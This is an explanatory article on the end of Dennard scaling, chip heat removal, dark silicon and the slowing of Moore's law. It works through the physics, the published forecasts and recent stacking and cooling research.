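# Chip engineers on the end of Dennard scaling, heat and the slowing of Moore's law

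## Dennard's 1974 scaling rules and why they stopped holding

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and five colleagues published a rule of chip design now called Dennard scaling. It says that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and lower its voltages by the same factor, each square millimetre of chip uses the same power and so gives off the same heat. For about thirty years each generation of chips held more transistors, which were also faster and used less energy per operation. In the 2000s voltages stopped falling in step with size, and the rule failed. Chip makers have since put several processors on one chip, kept parts of chips switched off and designed chips for particular kinds of work. Engineers disagree about how much further these methods can go.

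Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, while Dennard's rule concerns how much heat they give off. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors and no fall in power per transistor would eventually melt. This claim is slightly too strong, since transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, though more slowly, and designers avoided the melting by not running everything at full speed at once.

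### The transistor as a switch

Dennard's rules apply to the MOSFET, a transistor that acts as a switch with no moving parts. Current flows from one contact (the source) to another (the drain) through a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator. When the voltage on the gate passes a level called the threshold voltage, the channel conducts and the switch is on.

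Since the 1980s chips have used these switches in complementary pairs, a style called CMOS. One transistor of the pair connects the output to the supply voltage, the other connects it to ground, and in steady operation only one conducts at a time. So current flows mainly when the output changes, to fill or drain the small store of charge on the wires and gates that the output drives. The size of that store per volt is the capacitance. The energy lost at each switch grows with the capacitance and with the square of the voltage, which gives the equation on which everything below depends:

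power = (activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency) + leakage power

Activity is the share of gates that switch in a clock cycle, and frequency is the number of cycles per second. Leakage power is the supply voltage times the current that leaks through transistors that are meant to be off. For a long time engineers could ignore leakage. Voltage affects switching power more than any other factor, since halving it cuts the switching energy to a quarter.

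### What the IBM group found

The scaling rule came out of a memory project at IBM. In 1970 the company's research managers wanted a semiconductor replacement for fast magnetic drums and disks, at about a thousandth of what main memory then cost per bit, as Dennard's department head recalled in Critchlow (1999), *MOSFET Scaling*. The group had to shorten the transistor's channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. In a channel that short, the depletion regions around the source and the drain, which contain almost no mobile charge, start to merge, and the gate loses control of the current. Dennard (1981) explained that lowering the voltage and raising the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by the same factor shrinks the depletion regions by that factor too. Every other dimension can then shrink with them. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same at each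 corresponding point, so the electrons travel at the same speed over a shorter path.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, called the scaling factor κ (kappa) and worked out its effects on a whole circuit. Dimensions, voltage, current, capacitance and delay all fall by a factor of κ. Power per circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by κ², as does the circuit's area. Power density therefore does not change, and Dennard and colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

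They tested the rules at κ = 5. One set of transistors had a gate insulator 1,000 ångströms (100 nanometres) thick, typical of commercial parts at the time, and the other had one 200 ångströms thick. The group plotted current against voltage for both, corrected for the shape of the channel, and drew the small device's curves on axes reduced fivefold. The two sets of curves were nearly the same, and the threshold voltage had also dropped by a factor of five. The group attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, because they could not measure channel length that precisely. Better data from larger devices showed charge moving only about 10 percent less readily in the more heavily doped silicon. The test covered single transistors, and the group derived constant power density from the rules without measuring it on a working chip. Dennard later recalled that when he presented the work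 at a conference in 1972, the audience laughed at the idea of a 200-ångström insulator.

The paper's second table covers wires, which scale less well than transistors. When a wire shrinks by a factor of κ in every dimension, its cross-section falls by κ² but its length falls only by κ, so its resistance rises by κ. Signals take as long to travel along the wire as before, even though the transistors are κ times faster. Current density also rises by κ, which the authors flagged as a risk to reliability. Critchlow recounts that chip makers later held off these problems by keeping wires thicker than the rules prescribed, adding layers of wiring and switching to copper.

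### One generation, worked through

A typical generation shrinks dimensions by a factor of κ = 1.4, which doubles the number of gates in a given area. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives power density as gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock frequency × voltage². The table applies this formula to one shrink under the full rules and two shrinks at constant voltage. Its figures exclude leakage and are multiples of the previous generation's values.

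| | Full Dennard rules | Fixed voltage, same frequency | Fixed voltage, frequency up by κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Power density | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

If the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation, it is 32 times higher after five. The alternative is to make the chip smaller. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), with voltage fixed, a chip of half the area would use as much power as the full chip did a generation earlier and run 1.4 times faster. The industry had come to expect roughly a threefold gain in performance.

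Chip makers had lived with fixed voltage before. From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s they held the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work with older ones, and accepted the rise in power. They then cut power by switching to CMOS, since a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar chip in the older style. Voltage did not fall in step with feature size until the 1990s, when it tracked size at roughly 10 volts per micrometre, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM. So the industry followed the voltage rule closely for about a decade, though people usually say it did so for thirty years.

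Power density rose even in that decade, because designers doubled clock frequency each generation when the rules allowed only a factor of 1.4. They did this mostly by dividing a processor's work into shorter steps. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen thirtyfold along the way. By the time the voltage stopped falling, chips had little room left to produce more heat.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

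A gate's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, so lowering only the supply voltage slows the chip. Dennard's rules call for lowering both together, and designers did so for many years. But lowering the threshold voltage increases leakage current.

When a transistor is off, an energy barrier blocks most electrons, but heat always gives a few enough energy to cross. The number that cross falls exponentially with the barrier's height, on a scale that depends on temperature and is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Multiplying that by the natural logarithm of 10 gives the 60 millivolts that chip engineers quote, which is the minimum change in gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold below threshold at room temperature. Real gates control the barrier imperfectly and real chips run warm, so the National Research Council uses about 100 millivolts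 for each factor of ten.

The early cuts in threshold voltage added almost no leakage, but the last ones added an intolerable amount. The council puts the current at threshold at about one microampere per micrometre of transistor width. With a threshold of 800 millivolts, the historical norm, a transistor one micrometre wide leaks a hundred-millionth of that when it is off, so a chip with 100 million of them, all off, leaks about one microampere. Lowering the threshold to 200 millivolts raises the chip's leakage a millionfold, to one ampere, and lowering it by another 100 millivolts raises it to ten amperes.

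Dennard and his colleagues already knew this in 1974. They listed the slope of the current below threshold as one area where their devices failed to scale, since it was the same in the small transistor as in the large one. They considered lowering the temperature by a factor of κ, which for their fivefold shrink would have meant running the chip at about 60 kelvins. They rejected this because charge would then move more easily through the silicon and upset the rest of the rules. At room temperature, they wrote, "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They were worried about dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away. The problem hardly mattered yet for logic chips with thresholds near a volt.

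Once leakage counts, the best threshold voltage is a compromise. Horowitz and colleagues calculated it for a simple gate at the 90-nanometre node, or manufacturing generation. The best threshold was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. Lowering the supply therefore meant raising the threshold, and both changes slowed the gate. At the optimum, leakage comes to about 30 percent of switching power. Chip designers of the period accepted this leakage deliberately, because it saved a larger amount of switching power.

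Dennard's rules also require the gate insulator to thin along with everything else. By the early 2000s, the 200 ångströms that had amused the 1972 audience had shrunk to a few atoms, thin enough for electrons to pass through by quantum tunnelling. Kim, Austin and colleagues expected that "high-k" materials could bring this second kind of leakage under control by 2010, because they let the gate act on the channel just as strongly through a thicker layer. The 60-millivolt limit had no similar remedy, because it depends on temperature and the charge of the electron. Transistors made of nanotubes or graphene have the same limit if they work by raising and lowering an energy barrier.

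Researchers are still looking for a different kind of switch. In *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor*, Awale, Klymenko and colleagues (2026) modelled a transistor whose gate changes the electronic structure of the channel, which is made of two stacked sheets of graphene. In their simulation, it needs only 15 millivolts per tenfold change in current at room temperature. But its on current is only about 100 times its off current, and the National Research Council put the ratio that logic requires at around 10,000. The researchers expect other channel materials to do better but have not yet modelled them.

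### When it failed

Published dates for the end of Dennard scaling range from about 2001 to 2012. The Register's *Future of computing crystal-balled by top chip boffins* (2011) reports that Intel's Shekhar Borkar and Mark Bohr, and Federico Faggin, who helped create the first commercial microprocessor, agreed it had become clear about a decade earlier that pure Dennard scaling would not be enough. SemiWiki's report on a talk by Intel's Tahir Ghani puts the end of the era in 2005. Hennessy and Patterson write in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019) that Dennard scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and faded "to almost nothing by 2012".

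The dates differ mostly because people measure different quantities. Mark Horowitz has given two. In the 2005 paper, he and his colleagues looked at supply voltage, which stopped falling in step with feature size at the 130-nanometre node, in production from about 2001 (and a node earlier in the fastest processors). In a 2014 talk reported by Lipsky (2014) in *ISSCC Keynote*, he said the industry hit its power limit in the mid-2000s. Both can be true, since the voltage stalls first and the heat builds up over the next generation or two. Hennessy and Patterson plot power per unit of chip area, which shows the effect later still and also reflects what designers did in the meantime to limit heat, such as no longer raising clock speeds. The early date is right for the physical cause, while 2005 to 2007 is better for the consequences that computer buyers would have noticed.

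### Bohr's reply

Mark Bohr, then one of Intel's most senior process engineers, accepted that the 1974 scaling rules no longer held. He argued that shrinking transistors was still worthwhile, because new materials and transistor shapes could provide the improvements that scaling alone no longer did. For example, Intel began selling processors with strained silicon, whose distorted crystal lets charge move more easily, in 2004, and introduced high-k insulators with metal gates in 2007. From 2012, its transistors used a raised fin as the channel, with the gate wrapped around three of its sides.

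Horowitz and colleagues had been doubtful in 2005, when they wondered whether ever shorter channels would go on bringing "strong returns". If a chip of constant size holds twice as many gates each generation, the average power per gate has to halve. Lower capacitance reduces it by a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.4 has to come from a slow further decline in voltage, gates that switch less often, or smaller chips.

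Better materials help lower the voltage, since a transistor that carries more current can run at the same speed on a lower supply, but the voltage has still fallen slowly. The 10-volts-per-micrometre rule gives 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre node. Some two decades later, Lammers reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was presenting its N2 transistors as especially good below 0.6 volts. That is roughly one halving, which under Dennard's rules takes only two generations. New transistor shapes can also help only so much. Wrapping the gate around the channel improves its control over the barrier, but even perfect control only gets a transistor down to the 60-millivolt limit. The National Research Council's figure for ordinary transistors was about 1.3 times that limit, so better control could provide a one-time improvement of at most a factor of 1.3.

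Energy efficiency improved about as much as the 2005 arithmetic implied. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC said performance per watt improved 2.8 times per generation while voltage was still scaling, and about 1.3 times afterwards. The first figure is roughly κ³, the full Dennard gain, and the second is slightly less than κ, or about what capacitance scaling alone provides. *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies* (2010), an IBM paper that Dennard co-wrote, likewise treats voltage as the fundamental limit on efficiency.

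Bohr was right that the industry would find it worthwhile to keep shrinking transistors, and it has done so for two decades. But new materials and transistor shapes never restored the old rate of improvement in energy efficiency. If a chip has twice as many gates but each uses only 1.3 times less energy to switch, a smaller share of them can switch at any moment within the same power limit. The part of the chip that must stay off later became known as dark silicon.

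## Power density, heat removal and dark silicon

Almost all the electrical energy that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the power a chip can use is limited mostly by how fast heat can get out. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's head of architecture, warned that if designs continued on their current path, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor within the decade and that of the Sun's surface by 2015, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). The comparison makes more sense for heat per unit area than for temperature. The Sun's surface radiates about 63 watts per square millimetre, while a large AI chip today gives off less than 1. Designers avoided the outcome Gelsinger forecast by changing course. One remedy he had suggested was putting several processors, or cores, on one chip.

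### How heat leaves a chip

Heat from the transistors passes through the silicon, a thin layer of paste or solder, usually a metal lid, and then a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate, before it reaches the air or water that carries it away. Each layer resists the flow. Engineers add these resistances together and express the total in degrees per watt:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

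Silicon chips have a maximum safe temperature, typically around 100 °C, above which they age faster and make errors. Leakage current also grows with temperature, so a hot chip produces still more heat. The most power a chip can use is the gap between its maximum temperature and the coolant's temperature, divided by the thermal resistance between the two. Manufacturers publish a thermal design power (TDP), the sustained heat that the package and cooling must be able to remove.

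Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, has a thermal design power of 700 watts and a die (the piece of silicon) of 814 square millimetres. That averages 0.86 watts per square millimetre, which slightly overstates the die's own power density because the 700 watts also covers the memory chips beside it. If the coolant arrives at 40 °C and the silicon may reach 90 °C, the thermal resistance between them can be at most 50 ÷ 700, or about 0.07 °C per watt. With a worse cooler, at 0.1 °C per watt, the same chip could use only 500 watts.

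Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, uses up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100, but it has two dies that are each about as large as the H100's, so its power density is almost the same. Each die loses heat through its own surface, so the cooling above it needs to be only about as good as before, although the whole system must remove twice as much heat.

A limit on power density protects the hottest spots on a chip, where arithmetic circuits can give off several times the chip's average heat per unit area. Designers can lower the density by moving busy circuits apart, but this doesn't reduce the chip's total power, which is limited separately by the cooler, the package and the wiring. To deliver 1,400 watts at roughly one volt, the wiring must carry about 1,400 amperes. In a phone, the battery and the heat a user's hand can tolerate limit total power to a few watts, long before any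 spot on the chip becomes dangerously hot.

Data centres are also limited by the electricity and cooling available to the whole site. Nvidia sells Blackwell Ultra in racks of 72, so the accelerators in one rack can give off about 100 kilowatts of heat. Better cold plates let each chip run at higher power, but a site with a fixed electricity supply can then run fewer chips. Better energy efficiency eases the limits on hot spots, each chip's total power and the site's electricity supply, which is why the slowdown in efficiency gains after Dennard scaling ended mattered so much.

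### Dark and dim silicon

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay off to keep the chip within its power or heat limit. Which part is off can change from moment to moment as different circuits take turns. Designers can also keep more of the chip on and run it slowly, which engineers call dim silicon.

An early experiment at the University of California, San Diego, quantified the problem for a phone-sized chip of 40 square millimetres with a power budget of 3 watts. The share of the chip that could run at full speed was 5% at the 90-nanometre node and 1.8% at 45 nanometres, and the researchers projected 0.9% at 32 nanometres. In *Conservation Cores*, Venkatesh, Sampson and colleagues (2010) at the same university called this limit the "utilization wall".

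From 90 to 45 nanometres is two generations, so the usable share fell by a factor of about 1.7 per generation. This fits the scaling arithmetic, which at fixed voltage gives a factor of 1.4 if clock speeds stay the same and 2 if they rise as fast as the transistors allow. The percentages are low mainly because the power budget was so small. Three watts over 40 square millimetres is 0.075 watts per square millimetre, less than a tenth of the H100's figure. At the H100's power density, about 20% of the 45-nanometre chip could have run at full speed. Real chips also devote much of their area to memory, which switches far less often than arithmetic circuits. So the experiment is better evidence of how quickly the usable share was falling than of how much of a typical chip would be dark.

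### The 2011 forecast

The best-known forecast is *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011). Chip makers had responded to the power limit by adding cores, and the researchers wanted to know how long this could keep improving performance. They combined models of transistors, single cores and whole chips, and projected them through five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres.

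Their device model used two sets of projections for transistors. In the optimistic set, taken from the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap, the ITRS, clock speed rose by 31% and power fell by 35% per generation. In the conservative set, based on predictions by Intel's Shekhar Borkar, clock speed rose by only 6% and power fell by 23%.

For the core model, the group gathered data on 152 processors and used 20 Intel and AMD chips at 45 nanometres to draw two curves, one showing the least power a core needs for a given performance and the other showing the least area. An Intel Atom core, at the low end, used 1.89 watts, while a core of Intel's much faster Nehalem design used 31.25 watts. Power rises faster than performance along the power curve, so the fastest core needs roughly twice as much power per unit of performance as the slowest.

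The multicore model then filled a chip with these cores. The number that can run is whichever is smaller, the area budget divided by the area of one core or the power budget divided by the power of one core. For identical cores, the basic version of the model calculates the speedup with Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − f)/S + f/(N × S)]

Here f is the share of the work that can run in parallel, N is the number of cores and S is the speed of each core relative to the baseline. If f is 0.9, even an unlimited number of cores gives a speedup of at most 10 × S. The group applied a more detailed version of the model, which included memory delays, to twelve programs from PARSEC, a set of highly parallel benchmarks. The values of f for these programs ranged from 0.75 to 0.9999. The group considered chips with a few powerful cores, as in a CPU, and chips with many simple ones, as in a GPU, and tried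 four ways of combining large and small cores for each type.

They limited the cores to 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the power and area of four Nehalem cores without their larger caches. For each program and generation, they searched for the best design, adding cores until power or area ran out, or until doubling the number of cores improved performance by less than 10%. They counted the remaining area as dark.

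Under the ITRS projections, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than 50% at 8 nanometres. The table gives the forecasts for 8 nanometres, with speedups relative to a four-core Nehalem chip at 45 nanometres.

| | ITRS projections | Conservative projections |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, relative to 45 nm | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Power of one core, relative to 45 nm | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Average speedup, CPU-like chip | 7.9 | 3.5 |
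| Average speedup, GPU-like chip | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest speedup on any program | 46.6 | 10.9 |

The first two rows account for most of the dark area. After five generations, 32 copies of a core fit where one did before. If each copy uses 0.12 times the original power, the old power budget can run only about eight. Under the conservative projections, it can run four or five. Smaller, more efficient cores recover part of the difference.

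If performance had doubled every generation, chips would have been 32 times faster by the end. The group described the shortfall as a "nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between 32 and the forecast speedup of 7.9. The target is about 4 times the forecast. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) gave a slightly higher conservative speedup of 3.7 and called the gap 28-fold, which is again a difference. The target is between 8 and 9 times that speedup.

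The forecast covers five generations of shrinking, however long those take, and its dates are less certain than its speedups. The 2011 paper gave the 7.9-fold gain as the total through 2024, while the 2013 version put 8-nanometre chips in 2018 and spread the same gain over ten years, or 23% a year.

### Objections to the forecast

Power limits account for only part of the dark area. The search stopped when extra cores no longer helped, so some of the area would have stayed unused even with unlimited power because the programs could not keep more cores busy. Engineers who quote the 50% figure as a pure heat limit therefore overstate what the group showed.

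In the Purdue University report *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued that designers should run more cores slowly instead of a few at full speed. Lowering only a core's clock speed normally makes little sense while its voltage can also be lowered, because lowering both saves much more power. But once the voltage reaches its minimum, only the clock speed can be lowered, and power falls in proportion to it. They pointed out that performance often falls by less, because a core spends much of its time waiting for memory, which takes just as long to respond however fast the core runs.

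Suppose a program running at full speed spends 80% of its time waiting for memory, a share calculated in the report from typical figures, and a chip has enough power to run either half its cores at full speed or all of them at half speed. At half speed, each task takes 120 units of time instead of 100, because computing takes 40 units instead of 20 while waiting still takes 80. With twice as many cores working, the chip completes about 1.67 times as much work. There would be no gain if the program never waited for memory.

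In the Purdue simulations, running all the cores slowly beat dark silicon by 81% at the 11-nanometre node on programs that used memory heavily, but the two performed about the same on programs that mostly computed. For business workloads such as transaction processing, where users also care about response times, the Purdue group slowed the cores only moderately and left some off. This increased throughput by 29%, with response times within 10% of the dark-silicon design's.

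I think the objection succeeds against the word "dark" more than against the forecast's main conclusion.

 
The Purdue group also assumed that total chip power could not rise, and their slower chips still fell short of one with unlimited power.

In the 2013 version of their paper, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote that "smaller chips are more likely" than half-dark ones, since customers have little reason to pay for silicon they cannot use. Michael Taylor, a co-author of *Conservation Cores*, later described four responses to the problem: smaller chips, dim silicon, specialised circuits that switch on only for the tasks they suit, and a new device to replace today's transistors. Shrinking the chip makes it harder to cool, because the same total power then passes through a smaller area. Hardavellas (2012) also favoured filling the dark area with specialised cores, the approach that Hennessy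 and Patterson later championed.

### What happened to the fixed budgets

Chip makers exceeded the forecast's 125-watt budget. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server processor from 2024, has 192 cores and a TDP of 500 watts, while the four-core Nehalem chip in the forecast had a TDP of 130 watts. Power per core fell from about 32 watts to 2.6, but the whole chip uses nearly four times as much power. At 130 watts, the newer design could run about 50 cores, consistent with the forecast's typical figure of fewer than 64. AMD also exceeded the forecast's area budget by spreading the cores over a dozen dies.

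The EPYC's cores have a base clock speed of 2.25 gigahertz and can reach 3.7 when conditions allow, while the Nehalem chip ran at 3.2. The EPYC is an ordinary commercial product that uses dim silicon, much as the Purdue group recommended. The ITRS projections were far too optimistic about clock speed. They implied almost 12 gigahertz for one of the Intel chips in the study, but today's fastest desktop processors peak at around 6.

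Manufacturers do not publish how much of a chip is off at any moment, so the 50% figure is hard to check directly. The forecast still looks sound for general-purpose processors with fixed power and area. It was a poor guide to AI accelerators because buyers accepted much higher power and AI training has far more parallel work than most PARSEC programs. The group's model also left out specialised arithmetic units, which now perform most of an accelerator's calculations.

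### Cooling hotter chips

The rise from 130 watts to 1,400 required better cooling. For each degree it warms, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, a 1,400-watt accelerator needs about 2 litres of water a minute, or about 7,000 litres of air. Most liquid-cooled systems pump the water through a metal cold plate on top of the chip's package, so the heat must still cross the layers between the chip and the plate.

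Cooling inside the chip removes some of the layers between the silicon and the coolant. In September 2025 Microsoft reported that, in tests, liquid flowing through tiny channels etched into the back of the silicon removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%. By the thermal resistance formula, a 65% smaller rise would allow nearly three times the power at the same temperature, if the chip's wiring could deliver it. Manufacturers would also have to keep the channels from clogging or leaking for years.

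IEEE Spectrum (2025) devoted a special issue to chip heat, including proposals for cooling with diamond, lasers and oil. One is to add a layer of diamond a few micrometres thick close to the transistors. Diamond conducts heat better than copper, so the layer would spread heat away from hot spots. This would help with power density, but the cooler would still have to remove the same total amount of heat.

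### Why new chip structures run hotter

Two changes that help chips in other ways make heat harder to remove. The first is backside power delivery, which moves the power wires from above the transistors to below them, freeing space for signal wires. To reach the transistors from below, manufacturers must grind away nearly all the silicon underneath, which used to spread heat sideways. Simulations by James Myers and his colleagues at imec (2025), a Belgian chip research institute, suggest that losing this silicon could raise temperatures by about 14 °C. If the H100 in the earlier example warmed by 64 °C instead of 50 °C, its power would have to fall by about a fifth to bring the rise back to 50 °C.

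3D stacking raises power density because two equal layers produce twice the heat above the same area. Heat from the layer farther from the cooler must also pass through the nearer one. With the same cooler, each layer would have to use less than half the power it could use alone. So stacking can double the number of transistors in a given area without increasing how many can run at full speed, and the extra ones may have to stay dark or dim. Shorter wires between layers save some energy, which partly offsets the tighter power limit.

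The order of the layers also affects how hot a chip runs. Imec's engineers simulated an 80-core server chip with backside power and with memory stacked between the logic and the cooler. It ran about 20 °C hotter than a flat chip with conventional power wiring. Putting the logic on the cooler's side reduced the difference to about 15 °C, even with heat spread unevenly across the chip.

Current AI accelerators have their memory stacks beside the GPU. Placing them on top would shorten the connections, but the GPU reached 140.7 °C when imec (2025) simulated this design during AI training. The engineers cut this to 70.8 °C by removing a layer from the memory stacks, merging memory dies, cooling both sides of the package and dimming the GPU by lowering its clock speed. That is about as cool as current side-by-side designs, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck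 in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025), though training steps took 28% longer.

These temperatures come from simulations, and engineers need hardware to check them. MIT's *New chip tests cooling solutions for stacked microelectronics* (2025) describes a chip built for this purpose at the university's Lincoln Laboratory. The chip produces as much heat as a high-performance processor, including in small hot spots, and measures how well a cooling system works when the chip is inside a stack.

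### The Illinois three-layer chip

In May 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced a chip with three layers of silicon transistors, each made directly on top of the last. McEachran (2026), in *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other*, reported that they had built it "without the chip overheating". The heat problem they solved arises during manufacturing rather than when the chip is running.

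Making good silicon transistors normally takes temperatures of about 1,000 °C, which would destroy the metal wiring of any layer already in place. Manufacturers therefore try to keep every later step below 400 °C. *A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026) describes how an Illinois team did the high-temperature work beforehand on a separate piece of silicon. They added the necessary impurities to it, peeled off a membrane at most 10 nanometres thick and rolled it onto the finished layer below at no more than 200 °C. They then made transistors that need no further high-temperature treatment. Between 98% and 100% of these transistors worked, and they carried at least three to four times as much current as those in earlier stacks made from other materials.

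O'Boyle's account gives no temperatures for the chip in use. Each layer had only 625 transistors, compared with 208 billion in Blackwell Ultra, so the demonstration could hardly have tested the heat of a large processor. Membranes this thin also leave very little silicon to spread heat sideways. Nield (2026) reports in *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* that the chips still need higher voltages than normal. If a stack needed 1.4 times the usual voltage, it would give off about twice as much heat each time a transistor switched.

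## The slowing of Moore's law and the case for specialised chips

Whether stacking layers of transistors continues Moore's law depends on which quantity the law describes. Engineers apply it to transistors per unit area, transistors per package (which may hold several dies), cost per transistor, or performance for a given price. Moore's 1965 article was about the number of components per chip that minimised the cost of each, so it covered both count and cost.

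### Counting transistors in different ways

Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. Its silicon measured about 12 square millimetres. Blackwell Ultra, 54 years later, has 208 billion transistors on more than a hundred times the area. Over that period, transistors per package doubled every 2.04 years on average, almost exactly the rate Moore projected in 1975. Transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.8 years, and the rest of the increase came from making dies larger and putting two in a package.

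The best-known public dispute mixed up two of these measures. Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink* recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead in 2022 and Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, said the opposite a few days later. Huang was defending the price of new graphics cards, and meant that chip makers could no longer offer twice the performance at the same cost every year and a half. Gelsinger was counting transistors per package, which he expected to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. Both could be right, and even Gelsinger's target needed a doubling only every 2.4 years. Late in 2023 he put the actual pace at closer to three years. Each man's measure also suited his business, since Nvidia buys its chips from TSMC while Intel was trying to win customers for its own factories.

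Godfrey Cheng, TSMC's head of marketing, wrote in 2019 that Moore's law was alive because it concerned density, the number of transistors per unit area, and that people who thought otherwise were looking at performance. Jim Keller, who has led chip design teams at AMD, Tesla and Intel, made a similar case in a talk that year. He counted the transistors that engineers could still add by shrinking and stacking them.

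The evidence on cost supports Huang. TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3* reports that in 2012 the cost of a transistor began to fall more slowly than Moore had predicted. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl", though they add that the industry has often proved its doubters wrong.

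### How far density has fallen behind

Hennessy and Patterson compared Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 projection and found a gap of roughly 15-fold by 2018, which is almost four doublings, or about eight years' delay. They date the start of the slowdown to around 2000, which implies a doubling every three and a half years since then. But Intel's next manufacturing process was years late at the time, and TSMC was already making chips about twice as dense, so the gap for the industry's best process was perhaps half as large.

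A newer source is the MIT Processor Database, released on 17 November 2026, which covers both CPUs and GPUs. According to Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, it combines work by Neil Thompson's group at MIT with a collection that he and Zachary Schmidt began about five years earlier. In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Koomey writes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and plots transistors per CPU from 1975 to 2025 against a doubling every two years. His graph shows the geometric mean for each year, so it follows the typical CPU and would also dip if manufacturers sold more small, cheap chips. It leaves out GPUs, which have some of the largest transistor counts.

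Density gains in laboratory chips have slowed too. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a test chip with almost 100 billion transistors in the area of a fingernail, nearly twice the density of the one it announced in 2021. At Moore's rate, density would have increased by a factor of 5.7 in those five years. IBM achieved even this smaller gain partly by stacking transistors, and it expects products in about five years at the earliest.

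SRAM, the fast memory on the same die as the logic, has also shrunk more slowly than logic, a difference that averages for a whole chip don't show. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell took up 0.027 square micrometres at its 7-nanometre node and 0.021 at 5 nanometres, and stayed at 0.021 in N3E, the main version of the 3-nanometre node. N2 improved SRAM density by only about a tenth. An SRAM cell already uses the smallest transistors available, and random differences between them make a smaller cell unreliable. TSMC quoted a 1.6-fold gain in logic density from 5 nanometres to N3E, but a chip with half its area in logic and half in SRAM would have become only 1.23 times denser.

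### The Turing lecture

John Hennessy and David Patterson won the 2017 Turing Award for their work on processor design. In their 2018 prize lecture, published in 2019, they argued that the slowing of Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling had ended the rapid improvement of general-purpose processors. Transistor density was growing more slowly than Moore's law predicted, and power per transistor no longer fell fast enough to offset that growth, so designers had to do more computation with each joule. But the two main ways of making a general-purpose processor faster both waste energy.

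One source of wasted work is speculative execution. A modern core starts on instructions before it has finished earlier ones, and at each branch in the program it predicts which way the program will go. Hennessy and Patterson describe a core with 15 pipeline stages that starts four instructions per clock cycle, so it can have 60 in progress. About a quarter of instructions are branches, so the core must predict about 15 of them. To keep wasted work to 10%, it must predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, since 0.993 to the 15th power is about 0.9. In measurements, an Intel Core i7 threw away 19% of its instructions on average, and between 1% and 39% depending on the program.

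The other is adding cores, which runs into Amdahl's law. If 1% of a program must run on one core and the rest spreads perfectly over 64, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99/64) ≈ 39

If all 64 cores draw full power throughout, they use 64 units of energy for every 39 units of useful work, so about 39% of the energy is wasted. Hennessy and Patterson give a speedup of about 35 and a waste of 45%. Those figures are consistent with each other, but they correspond to a serial share of about 1.3%. The waste is an upper bound, because real chips slow down or switch off idle cores.

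They summarised the results in a graph of CPU performance on standard integer programs. The periods below follow their textbook.

| Approximate period | What drove or limited growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | Processors with complex instructions | 22% |
| 1986–2003 | Simpler instructions, more of them at once | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | End of Dennard scaling, move to multicore | 23% |
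| 2011–2015 | Amdahl's law | 12% |
| From 2015 | "End of the Line" | 3% |

(The graph labels the first era as a doubling every 2.5 years, which would be 32% a year. A rate of 22% gives a doubling every 3.5 years.)

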